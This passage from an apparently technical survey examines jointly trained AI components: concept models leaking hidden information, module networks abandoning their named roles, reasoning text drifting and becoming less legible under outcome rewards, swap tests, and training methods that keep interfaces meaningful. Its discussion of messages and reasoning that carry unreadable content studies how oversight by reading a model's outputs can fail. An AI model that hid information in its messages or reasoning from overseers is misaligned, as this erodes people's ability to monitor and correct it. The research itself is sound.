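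Continuous concept scores can carry extra information even without joint training. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5, froze it, and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two scores. The images for the second task contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept labels were always "no", and a network given only those labels could reach just 50% accuracy. The second network reached 69% because a score for "is this a 4?" also reflects how closely a digit resembles a 4, which helps separate odd from even. Joint training adds an incentive to put more useful information into the scores.

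Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Mahinpei and colleagues found that it misled anyone interpreting the second component, because one concept appeared more important to the answer than it was. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to them will often be inaccurate. On this view, extra content is harmless if it supplies what the concepts leave out and does not interfere with them.

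Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model was restricted to these concepts, while the other could also use 500 unlabelled numbers. The second model was trained with an extra loss that rewarded correct answers when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, against 47.6% for the restricted model, and its concepts were almost equally accurate. The two models also used the concepts similarly. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, they shared an average of 4.3, compared with 4.5 for two restricted models that differed only in their random starting points. When the second model was trained without the extra loss, its overlap with the restricted model fell to 2.0.

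This is good evidence that named concepts can keep their meaning and influence alongside other content. But the 500 other numbers are still unreadable, so someone who inspects only the concepts sees part of the basis for each answer, as with the side outputs of a driving system.

### Modules that stop doing their named jobs

A component can also stop supplying the content that its name promises. *Neural module networks* answer questions by assembling small learned modules into a program. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a picture, the program is

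equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

The find module should select every dog, filter should keep the black ones, and the program should compare the two counts.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether modules trained only on the final answer did their intended jobs. People marked the objects that each module should have selected in 536 examples. The team then calculated an F1 score for each network's selections. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the available boxes did not always fit the objects.

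The most accurate module network judged 71.2% of sentences correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11. In the dog example, `find` missed one of the dogs because it also performed part of `filter`'s function. The answer was still correct, but anyone reading the program would have misunderstood what `find` did.

Part of the problem came from the design of the count module, which received the image features as well as the boxes that earlier modules had selected. Count could therefore do some of the selection itself, so training did little to make the earlier modules select the right objects. In one example, find's output was meaningless for most boxes, yet count still produced the correct number, three. A simpler count module that only added up the boxes' probabilities raised the modules' score to 0.28, while accuracy fell to 68.4%. Extra training on find and filter, along with other changes,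 brought the score to 0.47 at 68.7% accuracy.

The same thing happened with text. The team gave one network a module that could extract an answer directly from a passage, bypassing all the others. This raised the F1 of its answers from 60.8 to 63.5, but the intermediate modules' outputs matched the human annotations less well. When another module produces the answer, the final score no longer depends on the original module's message.

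Networks whose modules did their named jobs did not always generalise better. On images, the network whose modules were least faithful to those jobs tended to do best on unfamiliar combinations of steps. On text, however, supervising some of the modules' outputs raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3 on kinds of question absent from training.

Something similar happened in the generator–evaluator teams of language models described earlier. As training continued, the generators finished their first answers less often, so the message labelled "answer" became less likely to contain an answer.

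### Reasoning text under outcome rewards

*Language drift* is the gradual departure of a model's text from ordinary usage. It was already known in small neural networks. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues in which words changed meaning as networks learned to play communication games by reinforcement learning.

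Sullivan and Koller studied a single language model that writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer. This is not a message between two components, but the incentives are similar, because the reward depends on the answer and not on the text before it. They define drift as

LD(π) = E_x[KL(P_human(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))],

where x is the question, π is the model, and KL is a measure of how poorly the model's probabilities predict what people would write. They proved that drift has no upper limit when training only has to keep the reward from falling. The proof uses a model that writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the right answer. Ordinary supervised training on example solutions does set a limit, because it scores the reasoning text too.

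Another theorem shows that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that keeping reasoning readable will reduce performance, but the theorem does not show this, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. If people get a question wrong 10% of the time, a model that never gives the wrong answer has infinite drift, however clear its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

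Their experiments provide more direct evidence about readability. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either by reinforcement learning on the answer or by supervised training on written solutions, with five runs of each. They then cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and asked three other language models to guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question.

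The table gives the area between the two legibility curves. Negative numbers mean that text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than text from supervised training. In the last column, the readers were other runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

| Model | Read by other language models | Read by other runs of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.24 | −0.17 |
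| Gemma 3, 1B | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | +0.02 | +0.56 |

For Llama and Gemma, different runs seem to have produced different habits, much as the two runs in the y = 2x example produced different codes. The results were similar when the team compared checkpoints with about the same accuracy.

Qwen's text stayed as readable as it was after supervised training, and models from different Qwen runs could interpret one another's text better. Sullivan and Koller suggest this happened because Qwen could already solve many of the problems. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn new ways of solving problems. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. The reader models were also small, with about a billion parameters or fewer, so they may have failed on text that people could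 follow.

Much of the changed text is still ordinary English, so some shifts in meaning are easy to miss. In one problem, grooming a dog normally costs $100 and is discounted by 30%. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning labels the $100 "the cost of the dog", subtracts $30, and correctly answers $70. In another problem, it writes "2 − 25 = 23" and still reaches the correct answer. The reward did not penalise either mistake. The text about the dog could mislead a person, or another model that used it for a different purpose, into treating $100 as the price of the dog itself.

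### Rewarding the information in a message

Developers can instead reward messages for the information they contain. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with outcome rewards. Its method, CoSIR, trains teams on a game in which a table rates four options on five attributes as −1, 0 or +1. Each agent sees part of the table, and the team has to exchange messages in English to find the option with the highest total.

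Because every statement in the game refers to a cell of the table, the training program can check it. The program also calculates how probable the correct option y* is, given the ratings K_i available to agent i. *Team surprisal* is

Φ = −Σ_i log₂ P(y* | K_i),

and the reward for sharing a rating depends on how much it reduces Φ. If a message raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it reduces surprisal by one bit for each, or two bits in total. Repeating something that everyone already knows earns nothing. A false or unsupported statement cannot earn a positive reward, even if it happens to point towards the right option.

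Unlike an outcome reward, this check uses a fixed calculation to value each message by what its words ordinarily mean, whatever the teammates do with it. This matters for the recoding argument because if two agents agreed to write "good" for −1, their messages would fail the check even if they always chose the best option.

The team also trained models with the same procedure but rewarded them only for the final result. It then tested all the models on seven collaboration tasks that were not part of training. The table gives the average score out of 100.

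| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR outperformed the outcome reward by about three points for each model, but rewarding informative messages may not account for all of that gain. CoSIR also rewards agents for using the messages of others in their private calculations, and it credits each statement separately, while the outcome reward gives one signal for a whole discussion.

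Agents shared more information with each other after CoSIR training. On HiddenBench, where each agent holds facts that the others need, the Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. Disclosure rose from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. On tasks that split data among the agents, more agents listed all their own data and fewer reported only a result.

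In one example, four agents had to count how often the word "delta" appeared in their lists. Before training, they exchanged only counts, one of which was wrong, and all four gave a final answer of 18. After CoSIR training, one agent still miscounted its list, but it also wrote the list out, which let a teammate spot the mistake. The team then reached the correct total of five.

When another language model judged the conversations, the share in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, but the share in which they withheld information barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%.

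The published conversations remain in plain English, so the messages stayed understandable after reinforcement learning on team communication. But the researchers measured these changes only against the untrained models and do not report how the outcome reward changed the agents' messages. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding information can improve communication, but not that rewarding outcomes damages it.

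### Vectors instead of text

Language models can exchange internal representations instead of text. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) asks whether they would work better this way. It argues that converting a model's internal state into text can lose information and makes it harder to optimise communication together with reasoning.

Such vectors would let gradients pass between the models, but would also remove the fixed vocabulary that limits recoding. Any rotation of a vector can be reversed, so two models could settle on any of infinitely many equivalent codes, and no dictionary would show which one they were using. People would need a decoder to read the messages and would have to check that it captured everything the next model used.

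*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) points out that a supervisor can read natural-language messages without decoding them, but that these messages do not necessarily explain what produced an action, just as a correct list of objects does not show why a car stopped.

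## Testing whether jointly trained components can be replaced

Engineers can run a *swap test* to find out whether a different component could send or use a message. They replace a trained component without retraining the rest of the system and measure the change in performance. Reading the message can show whether it still matches its description, but not whether another component could send or use it. A company runs an informal swap test whenever it upgrades one model inside a working product.

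### Five swap tests

A drop in performance means something different depending on what replaces the original component.

| Replacement | What a drop shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Two components exchange roles | They do different jobs | Whether another component trained for the same job would work |
| A component with the same role from another training run | The original partners suit each other better than strangers do | Whether retraining would repair the loss |
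| An earlier or later checkpoint from the same run | The components have changed in ways that affect each other | Whether the partners share a private code, which all the checkpoints may have in common |
| A stronger model | The upgrade does not suit this system | Whether joint training is the reason |
| Any of these, followed by retraining the neighbouring component | The new component does not supply what the system needs | Whether retraining the whole system would do better |

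Swapping components between separate training runs is the most direct test of co-adaptation. As the y = 2x example showed, two runs can score equally well, yet a system that combines their components can fail.

Suppose a team trains a system twice. The first run produces an upstream component f₁ and a downstream component g₁, and the second produces f₂ and g₂. If S(f, g) is the score of a pair, then

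swap gap = [S(f₁, g₁) + S(f₂, g₂)] / 2 − [S(f₁, g₂) + S(f₂, g₁)] / 2.

If the original pairs score 80 and 78 and the crossed pairs score 50 and 46, the gap between the averages is 79 − 48 = 31 points.

The gap measures only how much better components do with the partners they trained with, so a difference in general quality between the runs does not create a gap. Suppose the first run's upstream component adds 6 points more to the score than the second's, and its downstream component adds 4 points more. The original pairs might then score 80 and 70, and the crossed pairs 76 and 74. Both averages are 75, so the gap is zero.

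Retraining the downstream component shows how much of the loss is permanent. If the original pair scores 79, a crossed pair scores 48, and retraining raises the crossed pair's score to 72, it has recovered 24 of the 31 lost points, or 77%. The downstream component can learn a new code through retraining, but it cannot recover information that the new messages leave out.

### Exchanging roles

Zhao and colleagues swapped the roles of the two agents in their 1.7-billion-parameter AT-GRPO team on Plan-Path, the route-finding task. The code-writing agent did the checking and acting, while its partner wrote the code.

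| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 5.0 |
| Untrained team | 10.0 |
| One role, trained and tested alone | 11.0 |
| The other role, trained and tested alone | 14.5 |
| The two combined after separate training | 16.0 |
| Team trained jointly | 96.0 |
| Jointly trained team with roles exchanged | 6.0 |

After the two models exchanged roles, the team did worse than it had before any training, which shows that they had specialised. The exchange doesn't show whether either model could be replaced by another trained for the same role. To test that, the researchers would have to substitute a code-writing agent from a second joint run.

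The 16% result doesn't settle the question either, because the agents trained alone had barely learned the task. Combining them could not show how well two competent agents would work together if they had not trained together. Joint training clearly taught the agents far more, but the experiment does not separate the skills they gained from how well they adapted to each other. AT-GRPO also rewards each role partly for its own output, which may keep agents from different runs compatible.

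Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried the same swap in *MAS-OPD* with a different training method. Two small models work together, for example as a coder and a tester, while a frozen 14-billion-parameter teacher scores every token they write. Training makes a token more probable if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did. The students learn from these token scores and not from a score for the final result, so this is not joint training in the strict sense.

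An extra term encourages the students to specialise. The teacher scores each token twice, once with instructions for the role that wrote it and once with instructions for the other role. The training program subtracts the second score from the first, multiplies the difference by a weight λ, and adds the result to the signal. If the teacher gives one of the coder's tokens a log-probability of −1 with the coder's instructions and −3 with the tester's, the difference is 2, and with λ = 0.1 the program adds 0.2 to that token's signal.

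Every trained system in the comparison lost accuracy on programming problems when the two models exchanged roles. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increased this loss by 3.80 points, and a further fourfold increase in λ added 1.22 points. The coder's accuracy when working alone hardly changed, but the team's accuracy on CodeContests rose from 9.3% to 11.5% at λ = 0.1. A larger loss from exchanging roles can therefore accompany a better division of labour and does not by itself indicate a problem.

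The exchange did not reduce the performance of a team that received role instructions but no training. Zhong and colleagues take this to show that unfamiliar prompts did not cause the losses in the trained systems. But both roles in the untrained team use the same frozen model, so exchanging them changes nothing. A better control would train each model separately for its role and then exchange the two.

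### Crossing checkpoints of one run

Components change throughout joint training, so an earlier version of one may not work well with a later version of the other. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) tested this with DAC, a system in which a searcher collects documents from Wikipedia and a generator uses them to answer questions. In the main experiments, one language model played both roles.

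An automatic check for the reference answer determines whether the searcher's documents are sufficient. The searcher receives a reward only if the documents are sufficient and the generator answers instead of abstaining. The generator receives a reward for a correct answer when the documents are sufficient, and for abstaining when they are not. The searcher therefore has to find documents that pass a fixed check and that lead the current generator to answer.

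The team gave documents from searchers at several stages of training to generators from several stages. They turned off abstention and measured accuracy only on questions for which the search had succeeded. Later generators did better with documents from any given stage. If each generator had instead become fitted to the searcher from its own stage, it should have done best with that searcher's documents.

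When the team compared only questions that every searcher had solved, documents from later searchers were at least as useful as those from earlier ones. Without this restriction, the later documents seemed harder to use because any given generator answered a smaller share of the questions correctly, but the later searchers had also succeeded on harder questions.

This kind of distortion could affect any swap test. Suppose an early searcher succeeds on 50 easy questions, and the generator answers 80% of them correctly. A later searcher succeeds on the same 50 and on 20 harder ones. The generator now answers 82% of the easy questions and 40% of the harder ones correctly. Accuracy on the questions where the searcher succeeds falls from 80% to 70%, even though the later searcher does better on both the easy and the harder questions. Swap tests should therefore compare all pairs on the same questions.

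Later searchers also helped earlier generators. The team found questions on which a generator had abstained even though its documents were sufficient, then gave the same generator documents from later searchers. With these documents, the generator abstained less often and gave more correct answers.

These results are encouraging, but the searcher and generator had little opportunity to develop a private code, because the searcher chooses which documents the generator reads but cannot edit them. The compared checkpoints also share a training history.

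A second experiment replaced the searcher with one from a different system. Search-R1 trains one model to search and answer in a single stream of text, while DART trains separate adapters for reasoning and for using the search tool. The table gives average exact-match accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Base model | Source of documents | Source's own generator (%) | DAC's generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
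| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DART | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAC | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Search-R1 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | DART | 45.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAC | 47.2 | 47.2 |

DAC's generator scored 0.4 to 1.7 points lower with another system's documents, but it still did better than the generator trained with those documents. Weaker search probably explains some of this small loss, since DAC's searcher found sufficient documents more often than the other two searchers.

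Calculating a swap gap also requires a score for the opposite pairing, in which the other system's generator reads DAC's documents. For Search-R1 on Qwen2.5-7B, the gap would be zero if that pairing scored 40.9%, because 42.3 + 39.6 = 41.0 + 40.9. A lower score would mean the original partners had an advantage.

### Components that work with new partners

Software agents often have to pick from thousands of *tools*, such as programs that check the weather or book a flight. In *Beyond Single-Shot*, Fang and Glass (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to split a request into steps and write search queries for the tools each step needs. They trained it with one frozen retriever and then connected it to other retrievers without retraining.

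The table shows how many points this planner and Re-Invoke each added to the retriever's NDCG@10, on a scale of 0 to 100. Re-Invoke prompts a much larger language model without training it for the task. Only some of the test tasks resembled the planner's training data.

| Method and tasks | With the planner's training retriever | Average with various retrievers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained planner, familiar tasks | +10.6 | +5.6 |
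| Trained planner, unfamiliar tasks | +7.1 | +5.4 |
| Re-Invoke, familiar tasks | +8.2 | +5.2 |
| Re-Invoke, unfamiliar tasks | +0.5 | +5.2 |

The planner kept about half its advantage on familiar tasks and three-quarters on unfamiliar ones. Fang and Glass acknowledge that using one retriever biases the planner towards that retriever's way of representing text. But Re-Invoke had never trained with any of these retrievers, and its gain on familiar tasks also shrank. Some of the drop in the planner's advantage may therefore come from differences between the retrievers, such as how much room each left for improvement.

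Replacing the retriever can even improve results. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh et al., 2026) trained models of three sizes to plan the steps of a request and select a tool for each, with BM25 as the retriever. Switching from BM25 to COLT, a learned retriever built for the same collection of tools, raised the success rate at every model size without any retraining.

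The method gives each stage its own task. The planner's reward depends on whether its steps lead the retriever to the right tools, with no redundant steps. The selector's reward depends on whether it chooses the right tool from a list. The selector trains on steps written by another model, not by the planner, so the two have little opportunity to develop conventions that work only between them.

Models can also learn to work with other language models in ways that carry over to new teams. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model alongside three larger frozen models and rewarded it for the whole team's result. They tested three *protocols*, or ways of working together, on eight tasks. The average gain for each protocol was between 4.0 and 5.4 points, and their method produced the best collaborator in 21 of the 24 combinations of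 protocol and task. The trained model also helped under protocols it had not trained with, and in teams with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8.

The cooperative card game Hanabi is another test of compatibility. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints. Teams that mix two language models have scored between what each model scores with copies of itself. For example, if the models score 20 and 14 with their own copies and 17 together, the swap gap is zero because 17 is the average of 20 and 14. Any mixed score between 14 and 20 keeps the gap within 3 points of zero, so neither model depends heavily on playing with a copy of itself.

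### What the successful swaps have in common

In all these cases, the components exchange ordinary text, documents or game moves, which have a meaning outside the system. Learned vectors lack such a meaning, so good results with text do not show that a jointly trained driving system's planner would work with another system's perception component.

In the tool-search and team-training experiments, the partner was also frozen, so it could not learn a new code. But the model in training can still learn to exploit a frozen partner's quirks. For example, a query writer might learn which words a particular retriever weights too heavily.

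These experiments don't establish that updating both components makes them irreplaceable. The large losses came from exchanging the components' roles, while most of the successful swaps put a new component in the same role. The experiments differ in both training and testing, so either difference could explain the results. A cleaner comparison would swap components between two separate joint training runs, keeping each component in its original role.

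Sullivan and Koller come closest to testing whether jointly trained components can be replaced. They found that reinforcement learning made two of three models' reasoning harder for other runs to follow, but those runs were not components working together in one system.

### When an upgrade fails for another reason

A system can get worse after an upgrade even if its components never trained together. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu et al., 2021) showed that improving one model can harm the models that use its output, even after engineers retrain those models. One of its examples was a system that detects cars and pedestrians with stereo cameras.

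A replacement component can be more accurate on average but less accurate where the rest of the system most needs it. Suppose a depth estimator is wrong by 1 metre everywhere. A new version is wrong by only 0.2 metres for 95% of the image, but by 3 metres for the 5% that shows pedestrians. Its average error falls from 1 metre to 0.34 metres, but the pedestrian detector now gets less accurate depths for pedestrians.

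Feng and colleagues found a similar problem in teams of language models. They measured a model's contribution as the team's score with the model minus its score without it. They then compared each model's contribution with its solo score, across five groups of models and three families of collaboration methods. The two had no statistically significant relationship in 12 of the 15 combinations, and were weakly related in the other three. In some cases, rewarding a model for its own answers improved its solo score but lowered the team's performance.

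The result of an upgrade also depends on how the system uses the new model. Zhou and colleagues replaced their trained 8-billion-parameter planner with Llama-4-Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters. The larger model did worse than both the trained planner and an untrained 8-billion-parameter model.

A private code between the planner and selector is an unlikely explanation, because the selector was trained on steps written by Llama-4-Maverick. But Llama-4-Maverick was shown which tools were correct when it wrote those steps. Without that information, it probably divided requests into steps that worked less well for the search. It succeeded on only 10.1% of requests when it did both the planning and the selecting, but on 30.6% in a different workflow that let it search and reason freely.

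### A protocol for a given system

A team that wants to know whether joint training has made its own components harder to replace could proceed as follows:

1. **Train several versions.** Train the system jointly five times with different random seeds. As a control, train the components separately five times, using the same starting models and a similar amount of computation.
2. **Test every pairing.** With two components, five joint runs give 5 original pairs and 20 crossed pairs. Keep each component in its original role, and test all pairs on the same questions.
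3. **Calculate the swap gap.** Do the same for the separately trained components. They have no original partners, so any pairing among them is arbitrary and their average gap should be close to zero. A clearly larger gap in the joint group is evidence of co-adaptation.
4. **Try the planned upgrade.** Put the same new component into both groups. If it adds 5 points to the separately trained systems but takes 2 points from the jointly trained ones, joint training accounts for a difference of 7 points.
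5. **Retrain the neighbour.** Freeze the new component, retrain the one next to it, and record how the score rises with the amount of computation. Compare this with the cost of retraining the whole system.

The 20 crossed scores are not independent, because each component appears in several pairs, so uncertainty estimates should treat the training run rather than the pair as the unit of analysis. The team should also analyze old generators with new retrievers separately from new generators with old retrievers, since the first pairing may work better. Rare cases should be scored separately too, because a good average can hide an important failure.

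Components from separate training runs may stay compatible because they started from the same language model. If the team expects to change suppliers later, it should also test a component built on a different model.

The control group also helps a team decide whether to train components jointly. Suppose the jointly trained pairs average 79 points and the separately trained systems average 70. If crossed pairs score 74, joint training is still better even when the team replaces components without retraining. If they score 48, the team has to weigh the extra 9 points against having to retrain after every replacement.

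## Training techniques that keep interfaces meaningful

A team that finds a large swap gap can either retrain after every replacement or change the training so that components stay closer to their intended roles. For the latter, it can restrict which weights it updates, add a loss on the messages, limit how much each component's behaviour changes, or vary the partners that a component trains with.

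These techniques protect three properties of a message that discussions of interpretable systems often treat as one. Suppose a perception component sends a planner the message "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". The message is *readable* if a person can tell what it means, *correct* if there is a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, and *used* if the planner's path depends on it. A readable message can be false, and a correct one may not affect the planner's path. Waymo's object list is readable and can be checked, but Waymo's planner may not use it. With learned vectors, the next component usually uses the message but a person can't read it.

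### Freezing components and taking turns

Freezing a component preserves its behaviour exactly, so earlier tests of it stay valid, but its partner can still adapt to its quirks. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes s3, which trains a search agent to find documents for a frozen generator such as Claude. The reward is the generator's accuracy with the agent's documents minus its accuracy with documents from an ordinary search. The agent therefore gets no reward for answers the generator would have got right anyway, but it can still learn which documents suit that particular generator.

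A similar system, QAgent, switches to a stronger frozen generator as the judge in its second stage of training. A stronger judge is less likely to answer wrongly when given good documents, though it may also answer correctly when given poor ones.

Moonshot AI used freezing on a larger scale. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that divides a task among sub-agents working in parallel (up to 100, according to Moonshot's announcement of the model). Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, and the training objective leaves out everything the sub-agents write. Moonshot says it chose this because training everything together can be unstable and makes it unclear which component caused a failure. According to the Hugging Face article *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?*, the sub-agents are copies of intermediate checkpoints of the same model.

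The orchestrator therefore has to write instructions that an existing model can follow. It could still learn phrasings that work only on these checkpoints. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot has not published enough for others to reproduce the training, so outsiders cannot measure how much freezing the sub-agents reduces performance.

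Developers can also train two components in turn, freezing one while they train the other, as Apple did with CoGR. In each of five rounds, Apple trained the query model for 10 passes through its data and then the item model for 5. The F1 of the retrieved items rose from about 0.16 to 0.40, with the largest gain in the first round.

Training the models in turns gives each one a fixed target during its turn, but it doesn't limit how much they change over several rounds. In *It Takes Two to Match*, the item model's vocabulary shrank and the query model's grew until they were about the same size. The share of phrases with three or more words rose from 12% to 31%. The keywords stayed readable, probably because both models start with ordinary English and the reward depends on human relevance labels.

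### Knowledge insulation in robot models

Freezing fails if the frozen component does not supply the information its partner needs. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with robots in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their system has a *backbone*, a vision-language model that reads camera images and an instruction, and an *action expert* that turns the backbone's internal vectors into movements. The backbone's language model has 2 billion parameters and the expert has 300 million.

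The backbone has already learned a lot about objects and language from web data, while the expert starts with random weights. If the two train together in the ordinary way, the expert's early gradients can damage what the backbone has learned. π0, an earlier model trained this way, picked up a piece of trash when it was told to put a spoon in a bin. Freezing the backbone prevents the damage, but the resulting model scored 0%, because a backbone that has never been trained on robot data does not represent what the expert needs.

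*Knowledge insulation* lets the backbone learn about movement without receiving the expert's gradient:

1. The backbone learns to predict the robot's actions as discrete tokens, in the same way that it predicts words. It also continues to train on image captions and questions about pictures.
2. The expert learns to produce the same actions as continuous numbers, which allow faster and more precise control.
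3. A stop-gradient blocks the expert's loss at the interface.

The expert reads the backbone through attention. Leaving out the part where it reads its own vectors, it computes

softmax(Q_a · sg(K_b)ᵀ) · sg(V_b),

where Q_a is the expert's query, K_b and V_b are vectors from the backbone, and sg is the same stop-gradient as in the straight-through estimator. The expert receives the real values of K_b and V_b, but its loss cannot change them. *FineART* (2026), which applies the technique to two-armed robots, states the result as ∂L_expert/∂w_backbone = 0.

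On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the model with the stop-gradient to reach similar performance. The additional token predictions increased the computation needed for training by about 20%, but the faster learning saved more than that. π0 also lacked the token loss and the web data, so the stop-gradient was not the only difference between the models.

A better comparison removes only the stop-gradient. Without it, the robot had trouble following instructions when putting objects in a drawer. It cleared a table well when trained on data from one type of robot, but completed less of the task when trained on data from many types. Continued training on web data could preserve the ability to follow instructions, even without the stop-gradient. Driess and colleagues ran only 10 trials per task for each system, so small differences are weak evidence. On DROID,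 a public set of robot tasks, the insulated system scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

The action tokens give the backbone a readable output, because a program can convert them back into movements. Driess and colleagues blocked the expert's access to these tokens so that it could not simply copy the answer. Correct tokens show that the backbone encodes a sensible action, but the expert may still produce a different one. LabVLA (2026), a model for laboratory robots, removes the token outputs altogether after training.

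Strictly speaking, knowledge insulation trains two components separately at the same time. The backbone never learns from the expert's result, and the method works because the backbone has another objective that is close to the system's purpose. By November 2026, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) described knowledge insulation as a refinement used in several families of robot models.

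### A separate loss on the message

Developers can also add a separate loss on the message, as in the bird and X-ray models with named concepts. If this loss compares the message with known labels, training favours correct messages in the intended format, but they can still carry hidden content.

The loss also does not make the next component use the message. Developers can encourage it to do so by making the message a bottleneck or by training the component on altered messages, as Espinosa Zarlenga did using the true concepts.

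*EGR* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such a loss needs to stay on. EGR chooses product advertisements for Snap, the company behind Snapchat. One language model turns each product and each user's history into a vector, and the system retrieves the products whose vectors are closest to the user's. Training uses two losses. The *item loss* pulls together the vectors of products that the same user engaged with one after the other. The *prediction loss* pulls the user's vector towards the vector of the next product they chose. The first 10% of training uses only the item loss. Training then adds the prediction loss, with a weight that rises from 0.1 to 1.

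Snap publishes only relative results. The table gives Recall@10 as a percentage of the full method's.

| Training | Relative Recall@10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method, with the item loss on throughout | 100.0 |
| Item loss fades out as the prediction loss fades in | 97.9 |
| Full method without its stop-gradient | 95.3 |
| Prediction loss only | 93.7 |
| Product encoder trained first, then frozen | 86.2 |
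| Item loss in the first half, prediction loss in the second | 74.4 |

Turning off the item loss halfway through training lowered recall by about 26% in relative terms. The EGR paper attributes this to the product vectors losing their anchor. But this schedule also kept the prediction loss off for the first half of training. A model that never used the item loss lost only 6.3% of its recall, so the late start of the prediction loss probably caused much of the 26% drop. The other results suggest a smaller benefit from keeping the item loss on, between 2.1% (compared with fading it out) and 6.3% (compared with leaving it out).

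The experiment also measured recall, but nobody tested whether the vectors kept their meaning. The item loss gives them only a loose meaning, in that nearby vectors represent products that interest the same people.

EGR's stop-gradient blocks less than the one in the robot model. It keeps the prediction loss from pulling a product's vector directly towards the user's, but the same network produces both vectors, so an update to the user's vector also changes the product vectors. In the robot model, the backbone and expert have separate weights, so the stop-gradient completely blocks the expert's influence on the backbone.

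### Limiting how far behaviour moves

GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, can also help to preserve messages. In its general form, the training program maximises

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is the reward, KL measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model writes ordinary English, the penalty makes a private code costly. It does not check whether the messages are true.

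Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, apply a limit to each agent at each update. Their teams consist of language models that take turns adding to a shared conversation, so changing one agent changes what the others read. To save computation, a training program might collect a batch of conversations and use it to update every agent in turn. The later agents then learn from conversations that the updated team would no longer have. TeamTR avoids this in three steps:

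1. Run the current team and score its conversations.
2. Update one agent to improve the team's reward, while keeping its change within a limit.
3. Run the partly updated team again before updating the next agent.

The limit for each agent is

average over messages of Σ_tokens log(π_old / π_new) ≤ δ,

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities of each token before and after the update. The team set δ to 0.01. If every message contained one choice between two equally likely words, a single update could move the probabilities from 50–50 to about 57–43.

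Xie and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much each round of updates improves the team. The bound subtracts a penalty for the agents' changes, which for n agents is proportional to n√δ if the program runs the team again before each update, and to n(n + 1)/2 · √δ if it reuses the old conversations. For eight agents, the multipliers of √δ are 8 and 36. The proof assumes that only one agent acts at a time.

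The experiments showed the same pattern. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, two-agent teams scored 83.5% with TeamTR and 82.1% with reused conversations, while eight-agent teams scored 87.9% with TeamTR and 58.7% with reused conversations. On AIME24, a mathematics contest, a team of three 8-billion-parameter models scored 88.1% with the limit and 68.3% without it. The score fell to 82.5% when the limit was ten times tighter and to 75.1% when it was ten times looser. TeamTR used 11% more tokens than training on reused conversations and took 12% longer per update, mainly because of the extra runs.

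#### Replacing an agent

Xie and colleagues also ran a swap test. After 20 rounds of training, they replaced the smallest member of a Qwen2.5 team, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the newer Qwen3-8B. They report an immediate drop of 18 percentage points on AIME24. The table shows how the drop changed as they added preparations one at a time.

| Preparation before the swap | Immediate drop (points) | Accuracy after 20 more rounds (%) |
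|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2 |
| Same system prompt for every agent | 12.1 | 67.5 |
| Also turning off visible reasoning | 8.7 | 73.1 |
| Also using one format for tool calls | 6.2 | 76.8 |
| Also aligning the new agent | 2.9 | 85.3 |

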